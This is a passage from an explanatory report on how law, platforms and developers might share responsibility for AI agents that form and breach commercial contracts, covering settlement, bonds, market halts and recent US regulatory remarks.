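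Automatic settlement could reduce the need for either bonds or courts. In *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert (2026) told Congress about transactions in which both sides' assets move together or not at all, which sharply reduces the risk that one side pays and gets nothing. Tarbert, a former CFTC chairman and now president of the stablecoin company Circle, adds that other risks shift to areas such as technology, liquidity and law, and that a payment can be complete on a network before the law treats it as final. This kind of settlement also does little for the thousand buyers, because their sellers promised goods a month ahead and may never start the exchange.

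### What the law requires in late 2026

No US federal or EU law requires halts, breach limits or bonds specifically for AI contracting agents, but older laws settle who is bound by an agent's contract. Under the US E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if electronic agents formed it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. That person then owes the usual damages for a breach.

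Some duties apply to every firm in a line of business, whether or not it uses AI. US freight brokers, for example, must have a $75,000 bond or trust fund to pay truckers and customers if they don't meet their obligations. A broker that hands its bookings to an AI agent still needs the bond. The amount is the same for large and small brokers, so it may cover little of what a large broker owes if it fails.

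US sales law also has something like a bond on demand. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a party with reasonable grounds to doubt that the other side will perform can demand assurance, and may suspend its own performance in the meantime. If adequate assurance doesn't arrive within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the law treats the contract as broken. This protects a single worried buyer, but if a thousand agents read the same rumour and all made the demand within a minute, the effect could be like a wave of margin calls.

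The law that comes closest to requiring a halt is the EU's AI Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to stop it safely. Those duties do not apply yet, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary buying and selling. Even if the duties did apply, stopping one system would not pause a market.

The House Financial Services Committee discussed AI agents at a hearing on economic growth on 2 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, Representative Bryan Steil asked whether smart contracts between agents needed more work. Tarbert agreed and said the industry was at an early stage. Representative Bill Foster argued that a legally traceable person must stand behind every agent in finance. In June, he had questioned whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent, according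 to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). PYMNTS reported no proposal for halts or bonds.

CFTC chairman Michael Selig came closer to the problem of correlated breach when he warned at a forum on 28 October that agents built on comparable models might trade in correlated ways, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). He also said that current rules assume regulators can identify each participant and its role. He gave the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries, where it is unclear who the customer is and whether the developer should have to register.

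Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that CFTC chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. The agency may write rules for AI used in trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. Such rules would probably not cover the thousand sellers, because the CFTC regulates derivatives, and US law largely exempts sales of physical goods for later delivery if the parties intend to deliver.

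### Reach, information, incentives and accountability

The disagreement is partly about reach. A developer can influence its model everywhere, except where people have downloaded and changed it. A platform controls only the contracts it hosts, and a law applies only within its jurisdiction. Tarbert told the September hearing that without US rules, agents might pay with offshore stablecoins that have weaker backing. Contracts could move abroad for similar reasons, though a firm that delivers goods in a country cannot easily escape that country's courts.

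Information is just as divided. The platform sees termination notices but may not know which model sent them, while the developer knows the model but not the contracts. Each platform may also have too few contracts to tell a real surge in terminations from chance. Suppose 1% of contracts normally end each hour, and a platform halts when 5% do. Ten platforms with a hundred contracts each would together produce about one false halt a day by chance. If they pooled their counts for all thousand contracts, false halts would almost never happen. A regulator could run the shared count, or require platforms to do so, without seeing the terms of any contract.

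Incentives are a reason to have someone other than the platform set the minimum standard. A platform loses fees during a halt and may lose sellers to a rival with looser rules. A developer that trains its agents to pay full compensation may lose customers, while much of the benefit goes to strangers further down the chain. Regulators have no fees to lose, but they may order halts too readily if people blame them more for a cascade than for a needless pause. Industry leaders also press them to hold back, as they did at a CFTC advisory meeting described in *CFTC's New AI Playbook* (Lothian, 2026).

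These differences suggest dividing the work. Law could require a verified owner for each agent, a minimum bond for large sellers and a shared count of terminations. Platforms could run the halts and throttles, since only they can act within seconds. Developers could train agents to compensate in full, and could certify which model an agent runs on. Firms could still agree on larger bonds or a standstill.

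Accountability is the hardest part to divide, because several parties may have contributed to one loss. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm liable as a whole so that nobody has to trace each decision to an employee. When an agent breaches a contract, the natural equivalent of the firm is the principal, since it chose the agent and keeps the profit. When a halt is mistaken, however, the platform causes the loss and the principal may have done nothing wrong. A platform that had to repay every such loss might wait too long to act, while one that never had to pay could halt the market to protect its best customers. A middle course would make the platform pay only when it had not followed its published procedure.
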